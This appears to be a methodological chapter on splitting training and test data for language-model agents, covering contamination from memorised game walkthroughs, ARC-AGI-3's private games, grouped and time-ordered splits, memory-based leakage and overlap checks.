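The split between training and test is different in generated environments. *ALFWorld* (2020) has 120 rooms and six types of household task. Its "unseen" test set always uses new rooms with new layouts, but all six task types also appear in training, and the same pairings of object and destination may too. An agent can therefore train on a task in one kitchen and be tested on the same task in another.

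Held-out games are a fair test of whether an agent can cope with a new layout, but a poor test of whether it can handle new kinds of task. Ma and colleagues checked that none of the 134 test games shared an identifier with any of their 3,553 training games. This check finds exact copies but cannot detect the same task in a different room.

ScienceWorld has 30 types of task, such as boiling a substance or growing a plant, each with many variations. *ScienceWorld* (2022) scored agents on held-out variations. According to *Sub-goal Distillation* (2024), the test variations include substances, animals and plants absent from training. But the procedure for boiling something stays much the same, and every variation takes place in the same small set of locations.

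*MTRouter* (2026), a study of software that chooses which language model should handle each turn, used a stricter split, training on 13 task types and testing on 12 others. But each of the 12 closely resembles a task type used in training. For example, the training tasks include melting a substance, finding the longest-lived animal, and testing the conductivity of a known substance. The corresponding test tasks are freezing a substance, finding the shortest-lived animal, and testing the conductivity of an unknown substance.

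| Test | What is new | What training already covers |
|---|---|---|
| JerichoWorld | Nine games | The *Zork* world and some spells |
| ALFWorld, unseen rooms | Rooms and layouts | All six task types, possibly the same objects and destinations |
| ScienceWorld, held-out variations | Some substances, animals and plants | All 30 task types and the locations |
| ScienceWorld, held-out task types | 12 task types | The locations and a close relative of each task |

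Neither ScienceWorld split holds out a whole environment, because the places and rules stay the same.

### What the model learned before the split

Researchers who hold out a game usually control only the fine-tuning, which comes after the model has been pretrained on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. If that collection includes a walkthrough of the game, the model has already trained on the gold actions in order. Pretraining normally counts every token towards the loss, so the model learned to predict those commands, not just use them as context.

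*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways for test material to enter training data. A web crawl can pick up a benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that explain its solutions. Text games are vulnerable to both, because Jericho's software comes with a walkthrough for every game and fans have published many more. A search for exact copies would miss a reworded solution.

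We can look for this knowledge by questioning a model about a game without letting it play. *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT could produce a walkthrough of *Zork*. The researchers then gave it a correct walkthrough and asked about the map. They concluded from its answers that it had memorised text superficially without learning how the places are connected.

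*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) used such map questions to test GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for contamination. The questions covered JerichoWorld's nine test games, *Zork III* and *Enchanter*. For each game, the researchers followed up to 300 steps of the walkthrough and mapped the places it visited. They then asked the model how to get from one place to another, giving it the game's title but no gameplay. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the exact sequence of directions.

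The model answered about 12% of the 1,650 questions correctly. Accuracy was 10.9% for *Zork I* and ranged from 1.4% for *Pentari* to 19.7% for *Ludicorp*. The researchers attribute the correct answers to common directions that happened to be right and conclude that the model had hardly any memory of the games.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The study did not measure how often guessing would succeed, and the scoring rejected any valid route other than the expected one. A model might also have memorized a solution as a list of commands without memorizing the room names. The result is reasonable evidence that GPT-4.1-mini could not reproduce these maps from memory, but it does not show that the model had learned nothing useful about the games.

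Larger and newer models clearly contain more knowledge of the games. When Cui and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on *Zork I*, its reasoning summary at the first step included the words "I know the classic walkthrough". It averaged 85.7% of the maximum score within 500 steps, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 100%. OpenAI's earlier o3 model had reached 20.9% in 1,000 steps. The reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another older model, referred to grues before they had appeared in the game's text.

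### Knowing a solution and using it

Knowledge of a walkthrough doesn't account for the whole improvement. Cui and colleagues observe that earlier models also began remembered sequences but fell into unproductive loops after a death or another surprise, whereas GPT-6 Astra recovered and finished the sequence. Models also don't always score highly on well-known games. GPT-6 Astra averaged only 39.5% on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, one of the best-known text adventures, and 10.0% on *Sorcerer*.

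GPT-6 Astra averaged 77.4% on JerichoWorld's nine test games, compared with 66.9% on all 54 games. The nine games still work as a held-out set for a small model trained from scratch. But a current language model remembers some of the solutions and discovers others, and the score alone doesn't show which are which.

In other kinds of game too, what a model knows about a game is only loosely related to how well it plays. *FlashAdventure* (2025) asked two models about particular situations in adventure games. GPT-4o showed signs of contamination and hallucination in three of ten questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed none, yet it played better. In one case GPT-4o knew what to do but failed to do it in the game.

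*lmgame-Bench* (2025) found that in *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom game that depends heavily on dialogue, models whose output was more similar to public fan transcripts tended to perform better. This could mean that memory helped, or that stronger models both remember more and reason better. The researchers also asked models to put shuffled frames from the first level of *Super Mario Bros* back in order, but models that did this better did not tend to play better. Memory of a script may be more useful in a game where the answers are text.

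### Recognising a game from a screenshot

Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *OmniGameArena*, tried to avoid the problem by building 12 new games. Before release they searched the web for the games' names, rules and task phrases, and excluded any game they found. They then showed one model, apparently a version of Gemini, screenshots from the new games and from games in three older benchmarks, and asked it to name each game and describe how it worked.

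| Benchmark | Games | Named correctly | Mechanics described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALROG | 6 | 66.7% | 100% |
| lmgame-Bench | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Orak | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| OmniGameArena | 12 | 0% | 50% |

The test shows convincingly that the older games are familiar. The 0% result for the new games is less informative, because a model can hardly name a game whose name has never been published. It mostly confirms that the titles are new. BALROG also shows that a model may know how a game works without being able to identify it. The model failed to identify two of the six games but still described the mechanics of all six.

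The 50% figure is hard to interpret. The model may have inferred the rules from the picture, since a side-scrolling obstacle course is easy to recognize, and that is ordinary understanding rather than leakage. But it also means that half the games follow conventions the model already knows, and experience with similar games could help it play them. Lin and colleagues built the games partly from ready-made artwork that other developers can buy, so some objects may also be familiar.

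Screenshots don't show how a game behaves over time, so a model could fail to recognise a picture and still apply a strategy it learned from another game with the same dynamics. The test also covered only one model, whereas the benchmark's leaderboard has twelve agents with different training data. Passing the test rules out easy recognition by that model, but the games could still share genres with games in the training data, and models trained after the games' release could have seen them.

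### Hiding names and generating variations

The easiest response to contamination is to rename things in the game. If researchers called the lantern a lamp stone and the trap door a hatch, an agent could no longer find its place in a memorised walkthrough by matching words. But the map and the order of the puzzles would stay the same, so an agent that recognised them could still follow the old solution by substituting the new names.

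A model may need very few cues to recognise a benchmark. In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, each puzzle is a grid of coloured cells, and the data files represent each colour by a number. The Foundation's prompt to Google's Gemini 3 mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the code the benchmark uses. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents this as strong evidence that ARC-AGI material was well represented in the model's training data.

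Procedural generation, in which a program builds new levels or layouts from rules, prevents a model from looking up one fixed solution, but it cannot make the rules new. In an *OmniGameArena* experiment that shows why this matters, four models played *LastStand*, a game in which floor tiles fall away one at a time, and each wrote advice for itself over ten rounds. Lin and colleagues then tested the best advice on variations of the game.

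In the first variation, which changed only the random seed, the advice still helped three of the four models but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 45%. In the second, groups of connected tiles fell together, and the advice lowered three models' scores by 36% to 76% because it had told them to find a safe tile and stay there. GPT-5.5's advice was to move briefly and then look again, and its score rose by 79%. The round scores used to choose the advice came from only five episodes each, so these effect sizes are rough. Still, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini gained in the first variation and lost in the second, so a test that varied only the seed would have missed the weakness in their advice.

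### Writing games that did not exist before

A newly written game can change the rules as well as the layout. Cui and colleagues recommend such games for future tests. They illustrate what a little-known game can reveal with *Break-In*, in which a cockerel guards a chicken coop. GPT-6 Astra connected a red hat with a rooster's red comb in its reasoning at step 177. It put the hat on at step 217, and at step 231 the cockerel inspected its head and let it in.

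This looks like discovery, since a model following a walkthrough would have had little reason to wait 40 steps before trying the idea. But it is a single anecdote, and the game does have some documentation, though not much.

Cui and colleagues point out that an obscure game can also stop being new once someone publishes transcripts of it, because these can enter the next round of training data. Their own release of 47,022 game logs could contribute to this. For games with restrictive licences they publish only the actions, seeds and scores, but a list of successful actions still serves as a walkthrough.

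One proposal is to have one model write the games and another play them, with a person reviewing the games in between. This would be much cheaper than commissioning human authors. But the two models may have been trained on much of the same text, so the puzzles might be predictable to the model playing them. The reviewer would have to check for familiar ideas as well as errors.

### Private games in ARC-AGI-3

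ARC-AGI-3 uses new games and keeps most of them from the public. An in-house studio wrote 135 small visual games, each with several levels and no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and the designers tried to avoid similarities with existing games. Twenty-five of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private and are used to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leakage. The last 55 are fully private and are used for the Foundation's competition.

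Keeping the test private was not enough in the earlier versions, because the hidden puzzles resembled the public ones. A developer could have had a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then trained on the results. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened, intentionally or not. The evidence from Gemini's colour code shows that the model was exposed to the benchmark, but not how. For the third version, the designers deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, with limited overlap in their mechanics.

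They also had a practical test of whether two games were different enough. Let $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ be the lengths of programs that solve games A and B, and $\ell_{AB}$ the length of one program that solves both. The games are probably too similar if

$$\ell_{AB}\le \tfrac12(\ell_A+\ell_B).$$

This rule is lenient. A program that solves both games also solves each one, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest solution to either. If $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the shortest possible lengths, the condition holds only when all three lengths are equal. The rule would then reject near-duplicates but accept two games that shared most of their mechanics. It could reject more pairs if the lengths came from longer, hand-written solutions.

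The score rewards efficiency. On each completed level, an agent that takes $a$ actions, compared with $h$ for a strong human player, earns

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

An agent that needs 100 actions where a person needed 10 earns 1% for that level, and later levels count for more. At least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it on their first encounter.

The leading models at release in spring 2026 scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on the semi-private games, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) has since reported near-maximum scores for coding agents on all 25 public games, but warns that this shows saturation of the public set only. Two of the models tested, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, came out after the games became public. The researchers withheld the benchmark's name and the games'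 identifiers, but acknowledge that a model might still recognise a game from how it looks or behaves.

The difference between these public and private scores does not measure contamination, because the private games are harder by design and the semi-private scores come from older models. The official tests also give models only a short general prompt and no tools, while the coding agents had software to help them build and check a model of each game. A fair comparison would run the same system on public and private games of equal difficulty.

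Memorisation alone can produce a perfect score on the public games. The Foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. For this reason, the Foundation excludes public scores from its official leaderboard.

Software built around a model can also be fitted to particular games. The Foundation hired researchers to build such software using three public games, then tried it on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. With one version of the software, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87, but stayed at 0% on another, BP35. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as evidence that gains on familiar games do not carry over to unfamiliar ones. But neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games it lists as targets, so the example better supports the view that gains carry over to some unfamiliar games than the view that they carry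 over to none.

*Schema* (2026), which tests an agent that writes programs to model unfamiliar environments, uses the 25 public games because the Foundation does not release the others for general academic use. Outside groups can therefore examine every step of an agent's play on the public games, which may be in its training data, but they have little access to the games most likely to be new to it.

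## Which split fits which claim, and how is it built and checked?

A split should reproduce the difference between the model's training data and the setting where people will use it. If the model is meant for unfamiliar games, researchers should hold out whole games. If it is meant for new tasks on a familiar website, they only need to hold out whole tasks. Holding out the website would instead test how well the model handles unfamiliar websites.

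| Claim about the model | Split | What training may include |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts later steps of a session in progress | Time-ordered, within the session | Earlier steps of that session, if the answers would already be known |
| It handles new tasks in a known environment | Trajectory-level | Other trajectories from that environment |
| It handles future tasks in a known environment that changes | Time-ordered, by whole trajectory | Only trajectories recorded earlier |
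| It handles new environments | Environment-level | Other environments |
| It handles new kinds of environment | By genre or domain | Environments of other kinds |

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) draws similar distinctions for medical data. A model that diagnoses new patients must be tested on new patients, and one intended for other hospitals must be tested on data from other hospitals. A model that predicts how a known patient's condition will develop can train on that patient's earlier records.

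The information a model may use during a session depends on what the system would know by then. Amini and colleagues point out that repeating the last dialogue act is a legitimate baseline when the system knows the earlier acts. In a test of generalisation to unseen dialogues, this baseline is only a reference point.

A row-level split matches none of the claims in the table. It would suit a program that fills gaps in partly labelled records, because the steps on both sides of a gap are available to it, but few next-action models are used this way.

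### Are grouped splits too pessimistic?

Clinical researchers have argued about whether holding out whole people makes a model look worse than it is. Saeb and colleagues defend the practice with an invented example in which a model has to diagnose Parkinson's disease from walking speed, with ten records from each of four people. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's walk at 0.6 and 0.2.

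If the records are shuffled, the model can score 100% by identifying the person instead of the disease. For example, it can learn that anyone who walks at exactly 0.4 is healthy. If each person is held out in turn, the model gets the slow healthy person and the fast patient wrong, so its accuracy is about 50%.

The researchers then compared the two methods on real smartphone recordings of 30 people doing six activities, such as sitting and climbing stairs. With shuffled records, the error was 2% even when the data came from only two people, and it hardly changed as they added more people. When they tested on people held out of training, the error was 27% with two people in the data and 9% with 30. It fell to about 7% when each model was trained on 29 people and tested on the remaining one.

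These figures show that the methods differ, but not which is closer to the truth. For that, Saeb and colleagues simulated patients, building each measurement from four weighted parts:

$$\text{measurement}=a\cdot\text{disease}+b\cdot\text{person}+c\cdot\text{record}+d\cdot\text{common}.$$

The disease part is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people. The person part varies at random between people, the record part varies between records of the same person, and the common part is the same for everyone. The researchers tested each trained model on ten additional simulated people to find its true error. Holding out people gave an estimate close to the true error, while shuffling records gave one far too low. The gap narrowed with more people, because individuals became harder to recognise.

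Two reviewers of the paper replied in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), where Max Little argues that records can cluster by person and still be independent of one another. Randomly dividing such records gives training and test sets with the same distribution, as the standard theory of cross-validation assumes, whereas dividing them by person gives sets with different distributions. In one clinical dataset, Little found that whichever person was held out, a feature's distribution differed between that person and everyone else. Successive records from the same person had an average correlation of only 0.06.

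Little says that a model may then fail because the training data lack part of the pattern, and that scores will vary widely when there are few people. Little also calls the simulation a toy model built to show the flaw that Saeb and colleagues had in mind.

The disagreement largely depends on where future records will come from. If they come from the same people, Little's argument holds and a random division can give a fair estimate. If they come from new people, the distribution in use will also differ from that of the training data, so the test should include that difference. For this reason, Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, sides with Saeb and colleagues on diagnosis. The same reasoning favours holding out whole games when the claim is about new games.

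Little's point about missing data still matters for new people. A test that holds out a third of the games measures a model trained on the other two-thirds, which may perform worse than the final model trained on all of them. The fall in error from 27% to 7% shows how large this effect can be when there are few groups. Holding out one group at a time reduces the problem, but Varoquaux warns that very small test sets measure error poorly and recommends repeated tests on 10% to 20% of the data. With 28 walkthroughs, that would mean holding out three to five games at a time.

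A grouped split also can't remove a misleading clue that all the groups share. Little's example is a dataset in which every healthy person is younger than every patient. A model could learn to recognise age and still score well on new people from the same dataset. The equivalent in text games would be a list of valid actions with the gold action always first. Holding out games would not reveal that the model had learned to choose the first item.

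Little advises running both splits and investigating any unexpected difference. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of 24 minipigs with three samples each, calls this the current best practice, assuming that shuffling overestimates performance and holding out animals underestimates it. That assumption isn't safe for next-action prediction, because a row-level split lowered the score in two of the three dialogue collections. The true value therefore need not lie between the two results.

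Clinical studies still split their data in different ways. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* describes two studies that randomly split pooled observations, one that held out participants, and one that did not report whether it kept participants separate.

Ecologists and mapmakers have had a similar dispute over spatial data. Roberts and colleagues recommended in 2017 that researchers hold out whole blocks of land, because nearby places resemble each other and a random split therefore underestimates the error in new areas. They also warned that blocks can force a model to extrapolate too far. Wadoux and colleagues argued in 2021 that spatial cross-validation is the wrong way to measure a map's accuracy. In their experiment mapping plant biomass, ordinary cross-validation was less biased than spatial cross-validation, although it too did badly when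 the samples were strongly clustered. They recommended testing the map at randomly sampled locations.

Here too the two sides have different uses in mind. A map of a well-sampled region mostly predicts values near existing measurements, so holding out large blocks makes the test harder than the actual task. Distant test areas are appropriate when the task is to predict biomass on another continent. Likewise, an environment-level split underestimates the performance of an agent that will only ever operate the 100 websites it trained on.

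### Building the split

The procedure is short, but the order of the steps matters:

1. Write down the claim and choose the group that has to be new, such as a task, a game or a website.
2. Search for groups that are nearly the same, such as two sessions of one game or two wordings of one task, and merge them.
3. Assign each merged group to training, validation or test.
4. Cut the trajectories into samples separately within each part.
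5. Check that no near-duplicate pair has one member in training and the other in the test set.

Cutting trajectories into samples before splitting them can leak test answers, because each action is copied into the context of the next sample. A standard shuffle ignores which rows came from the same trajectory, so a training sample can contain the answer to a test sample. Splitting the trajectories first prevents this because each context then contains material from only one side of the split. Researchers can safely cut first if they keep each row's game label and split by that label, but this is easy to get wrong.

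In a time-ordered split, the contexts of the first test samples may include data from the training period, as an exception to keeping the two periods separate. These samples have little history of their own, and a system in use would have the earlier data too. Training samples must not include data from the test period.

*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) carried out the merging step on a large scale. It used AI agents to build more than 10,000 computer tasks in about 200 programs, from spreadsheets to medical imaging software. A language model then compared pairs of tasks within each program and rated their similarity from 1 to 8. A rating of 3 meant the tasks shared some steps but had different goals, and a 4 meant knowing how to do one would directly help with the other. Higher ratings covered rewordings, duplicates, and pairs in which one task contained the other.

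The researchers treated each task as a point in a graph and linked every pair of tasks rated 4 or higher. They then found the connected components, which are sets of tasks joined by chains of links. If task A resembles B and B resembles C, all three belong to one component, even if A and C have little in common. Placing each component entirely in training or test guarantees that no linked pair is divided between the two.

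The model flagged 2,847 of 434,699 pairs, or 0.65%. About 94% of the 10,618 components contained a single task, so the merging hardly restricted the split. The program assigned the components one at a time, largest first, to whichever set was furthest below its target size. This gave 9,720 training tasks and 2,500 test tasks. A manual check found that the model flagged several harmless pairs but missed very few real overlaps.

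This split supports a claim about new tasks in familiar programs. It does not hold out whole programs, and the comparisons covered only pairs within the same program, so a training task in one spreadsheet program could be similar to a test task in another. Of the pairs compared, 98.2% received a rating of 3, so training covers many of the individual steps in the test tasks.

Aggarwal and colleagues trained a small model on a quarter of the programs and tested it on both those and the held-out programs. Its average score rose from 16.7 to 24.2 out of 100 on the programs it trained on, but only from 12.3 to 14.1 on the held-out ones. In this experiment and another that used half the programs, training on a subset produced 65% to 87% of the gain from training on all of them when tested on the subset, and 22% to 27% when tested on the held-out programs.

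This resembles the mixed-to-test comparison in *WILDS*, because both models face the same test programs. The 1.8-point gain on unfamiliar programs implies a full gain of roughly 7 or 8 points, most of which required wider training. But the model trained on all the programs also had more data, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference.

### When merging goes too far

Combining different kinds of link can put nearly a whole collection into one component. Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, measured this in six collections of instructions and similar documents. One of them, Doc2Dial, contains 31,602 passages from 488 government-service documents. Its largest component held 1.31% of the collection when the researchers linked only passages with nearly the same text, and 1.56% when they linked only passages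 from the same document. With both kinds of link, it held 98.80%, which leaves almost nothing for the other side of a split.

This can happen because a sentence that appears in two documents joins every passage in both. The largest component also grew to 41.64% in a collection of repair guides, but to only 1.49% in a collection of short descriptions of processes. Zheng and Xu knew about the repair guides before they chose the other collections, so we can't use the two failures out of six to estimate how common the problem is.

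Text games should be grouped by shared material that could reveal an answer or make a game familiar, such as a puzzle, map or magic word. Linking any two games that share a reply such as "taken" would probably put every game in one group.

A stricter definition of similarity produces smaller groups but puts more related material on opposite sides of the split. *Critical Mass* (2026) describes this trade-off for a library of molecules. If researchers had to keep any two molecules within a structural distance of 10 on the same side, they could not divide the library 80/10/10. They could do so with a distance of 5, but molecules that differed by a single ring substitution could then be on opposite sides.

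Large components can also make the test set unrepresentative. At the distance of 10, the median mass of molecules in the largest component differed by 122 daltons from that of molecules outside it. At the distance of 5, the training and held-out molecules differed by only 12 daltons. A test set drawn from outside one huge component may therefore be harder or easier for reasons unrelated to novelty.

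Uneven components also make it hard to control the size of each set. *Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification* (2026) links two recordings when one samples the other. When the links were split at random, 54% of the recordings in the test set also appeared in training or validation. Splitting by component eliminated this overlap, but dividing the components in a fixed ratio did not divide the recordings or links in the same ratio.

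Researchers can also keep the test set fixed and delete related material from training. *Beyond File-Level Splits* (2026) does this for files of written music, removing any training file whose inferred group includes a validation or test file. Grouping unrelated works by mistake then removes training files unnecessarily, while failing to group versions of the same work can leave them on both sides of the split.

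For JerichoWorld, this approach would remove *Zork II*, *Zork III* and *Enchanter* from training, along with 14% of the training samples. That seems reasonable for a claim about games in unfamiliar worlds. It may be too strict for a claim about the next text game someone picks up, because players also encounter sequels.

### Memory and retrieval

Agents can now get answers from stored experience as well as from training, so the split also has to cover everything the agent can look up. If a claim is about new websites, the agent's memory must not contain trajectories from those websites when the test begins.

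*FocusMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory for agents that operate websites. At each step, the system retrieves three complete trajectories that resemble the current situation and compresses them into a form the agent can use. The researchers exclude any trajectory that shares the current task's identifier, comes from the same annotated example, or has the same instruction once the details are replaced by blanks.

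The template rule catches cases that an identifier would miss. "Find a red jacket under $50" and "Find a blue lamp under $30" are different tasks, but the same clicks may complete both. The rule is worth having because Gan and colleagues' model did much better on WebArena tasks with familiar templates.

Zhang and colleagues applied the same filter to the trajectories that train the memory system, removing any that matched a test task or a trajectory in the memory bank. If training routinely supplied a stored copy of the current task, the system could learn to repeat whatever it retrieved, which would work poorly when no copy was available.

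The memory bank deliberately includes other tasks from the test websites, so the results apply to new tasks on websites for which the agent has examples. The average success rate across five benchmarks was 28.5% without memory and 48.3% with FocusMem. Zhang and colleagues treat the no-memory result only as a reference, because that agent had no examples from the websites. Their main comparison is with a simpler memory that reached 33.7% using the same bank and the same retrieved trajectories.

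Sometimes the only available trajectories are the ones in the test. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Trace2Env, a system that simulates an environment by predicting what an agent would observe after each action. It relies on a "worldbook" of rules and examples that a language model extracts from past trajectories. The researchers faced this problem for Android apps and software engineering, where they could not run the original environments to collect new trajectories.

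They used cross-fitting instead. They divided the benchmark's trajectories into five parts, keeping all trajectories for a task together, and built five worldbooks, each from four of the parts. The system then made predictions for each part using the worldbook built without it, so every trajectory served as test data once. The final score describes the method of building worldbooks rather than any single worldbook.

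Cross-fitting separates only what researchers choose to separate. Here the folds kept tasks apart but not apps. Long and colleagues report the results by how much the test overlapped with the worldbook, both here and for Terminal, a set of command-line tasks for which they collected separate trajectories. The table shows the gain in points on a 100-point scale.

| Test records | Number | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
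|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, task also in the worldbook's trajectories | 42 | 17.9 | 12.9 |
| Terminal, new task | 312 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Android, app also in another fold | 73 | 7.3 | 15.0 |
| Android, app in no other fold | 127 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

The Terminal rows compare the full system with a version that has no worldbook, while the Android rows compare the full system with a plain prompt. In both environments, the gain was much larger when the worldbook covered the same task or app. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the overall Android gain of 2.3 points came entirely from familiar apps. A claim about new apps would need a split that places each app entirely within one fold.

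For ALFWorld, the researchers used a stricter split than the benchmark's own. They removed any trajectory whose goal type, object and destination all matched those of a test task. This excludes the same task in a different room, which the benchmark's split may allow.

### Checks to run and report

The exposure rate is the most direct check. To measure it, a program searches the training contexts, the memory and any retrieved examples for each test observation followed by its gold action. The formula for a random split gives the expected rate, but counting matches in the actual data also catches coding mistakes. Under a correct trajectory-level split, any remaining matches should come from other playthroughs that reach the same situation.

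The count should also include reworded commands, such as "move rug" for "push rug". Researchers could adapt Jericho's test for valid actions to check whether two commands change the game in the same way. This would take longer than comparing text but would give a more accurate count.

The next check is exact-state overlap, the share of test situations that also occur in training. This is easy to measure in chess because a position has an exact description. In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) introduced LLAMIA-Bench, a set of six chess tasks that include predicting human moves and writing commentary. They checked that no test position appeared in any stage of training. Their model first learned from positions that a chess engine generated by playing itself, then trained on the tasks, so checking only the second stage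 could have missed a test position in the first.

Removing every repeated position isn't always desirable, since all chess matches share a starting position and many share an opening. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) measures the overlap and reports separate scores instead. Its models take a list of moves as input and output the position of every piece. Only 5 of the 10,000 human matches in the test set also appeared in full in training, but 22.5% of the test positions and 17.2% of the opening move sequences did. Accuracy stayed between 99.93% and 99.98% on positions or sequences absent from training, so memorised positions do not explain the high scores. That conclusion might not hold for predicting a player's next move, where remembering an opening is more useful.

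A lookup baseline shows how much of a model's score copying alone could achieve. For text games, researchers could run a nearest-neighbour method and a program that searches the training contexts for each test answer. On a clean environment-level split, the search should almost never find an answer. If the nearest-neighbour method scores close to the model, the test provides little evidence that the model can do more than match similar situations.

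Long and colleagues ran a variation of this check, giving the simulator five raw steps from past trajectories instead of a worldbook. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the average score was 69.5 with a plain prompt, 73.8 with the raw steps and 75.9 with the full system. Retrieving similar records therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement, without the rules or the more elaborate software. The raw steps came from the same permitted trajectories as the worldbook, so the gain measures how useful simple retrieval is and is not evidence of a leak.

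Papers should report the score and number of samples for each environment alongside the average. The scores reveal failures such as *Deephome* and let other researchers calculate uncertainty over games. The game-by-game comparison of PASA and CALM was possible only because Towle and Zhou published these scores. A list of the games in each set is just as important, because readers can use it to look for sequels and overlap with other training data. For models with a row-level split, researchers can also compare test samples whose neighbour went to training with those whose neighbour did not, as in the dialogue study.

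### What text matching misses

Many developers check for contamination by counting shared n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. This works well for copied exam questions but poorly for actions. The command "down" is one word, so a search for shared sequences of eight or 13 words cannot detect it on its own. Such a search may reveal that two contexts share a room description, but not whether one contains the other's answer. It can also flag harmless stock text.

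An n-gram search can miss the similarity between tasks that are closely related by design. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) generated 1,170 training tasks aimed at the computing and mathematics sections of a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. They found that none of these tasks shared a sequence of eight or 13 words with the evaluation tasks, which is good evidence that they did not copy the test questions. But their generators deliberately covered the same seven areas as the test, so the result does not show that the kinds of task were new.

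Developers increasingly combine several methods. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) uses word overlap to select suspicious pairs, then reviews their meaning. It reviewed 190 pairs and found no contamination. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adds embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and has Claude Opus 4.6 judge the closest matches. This can catch a reworded question, but it compares only the user's message or the task prompt, so it could miss a solution elsewhere in a training trajectory.

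*CalibForge* (2026) replaces file paths, web addresses and numbers with standard placeholders before comparing task texts, then looks for structural evidence of overlap, such as tasks that write to the same output location or share test functions. Two tasks with different descriptions can require the same program, and their tests are more likely than their descriptions to reveal this.

The equivalent for text games would be to compare maps, puzzle dependencies and sequences of successful actions, which stay the same when someone only renames a game's objects.
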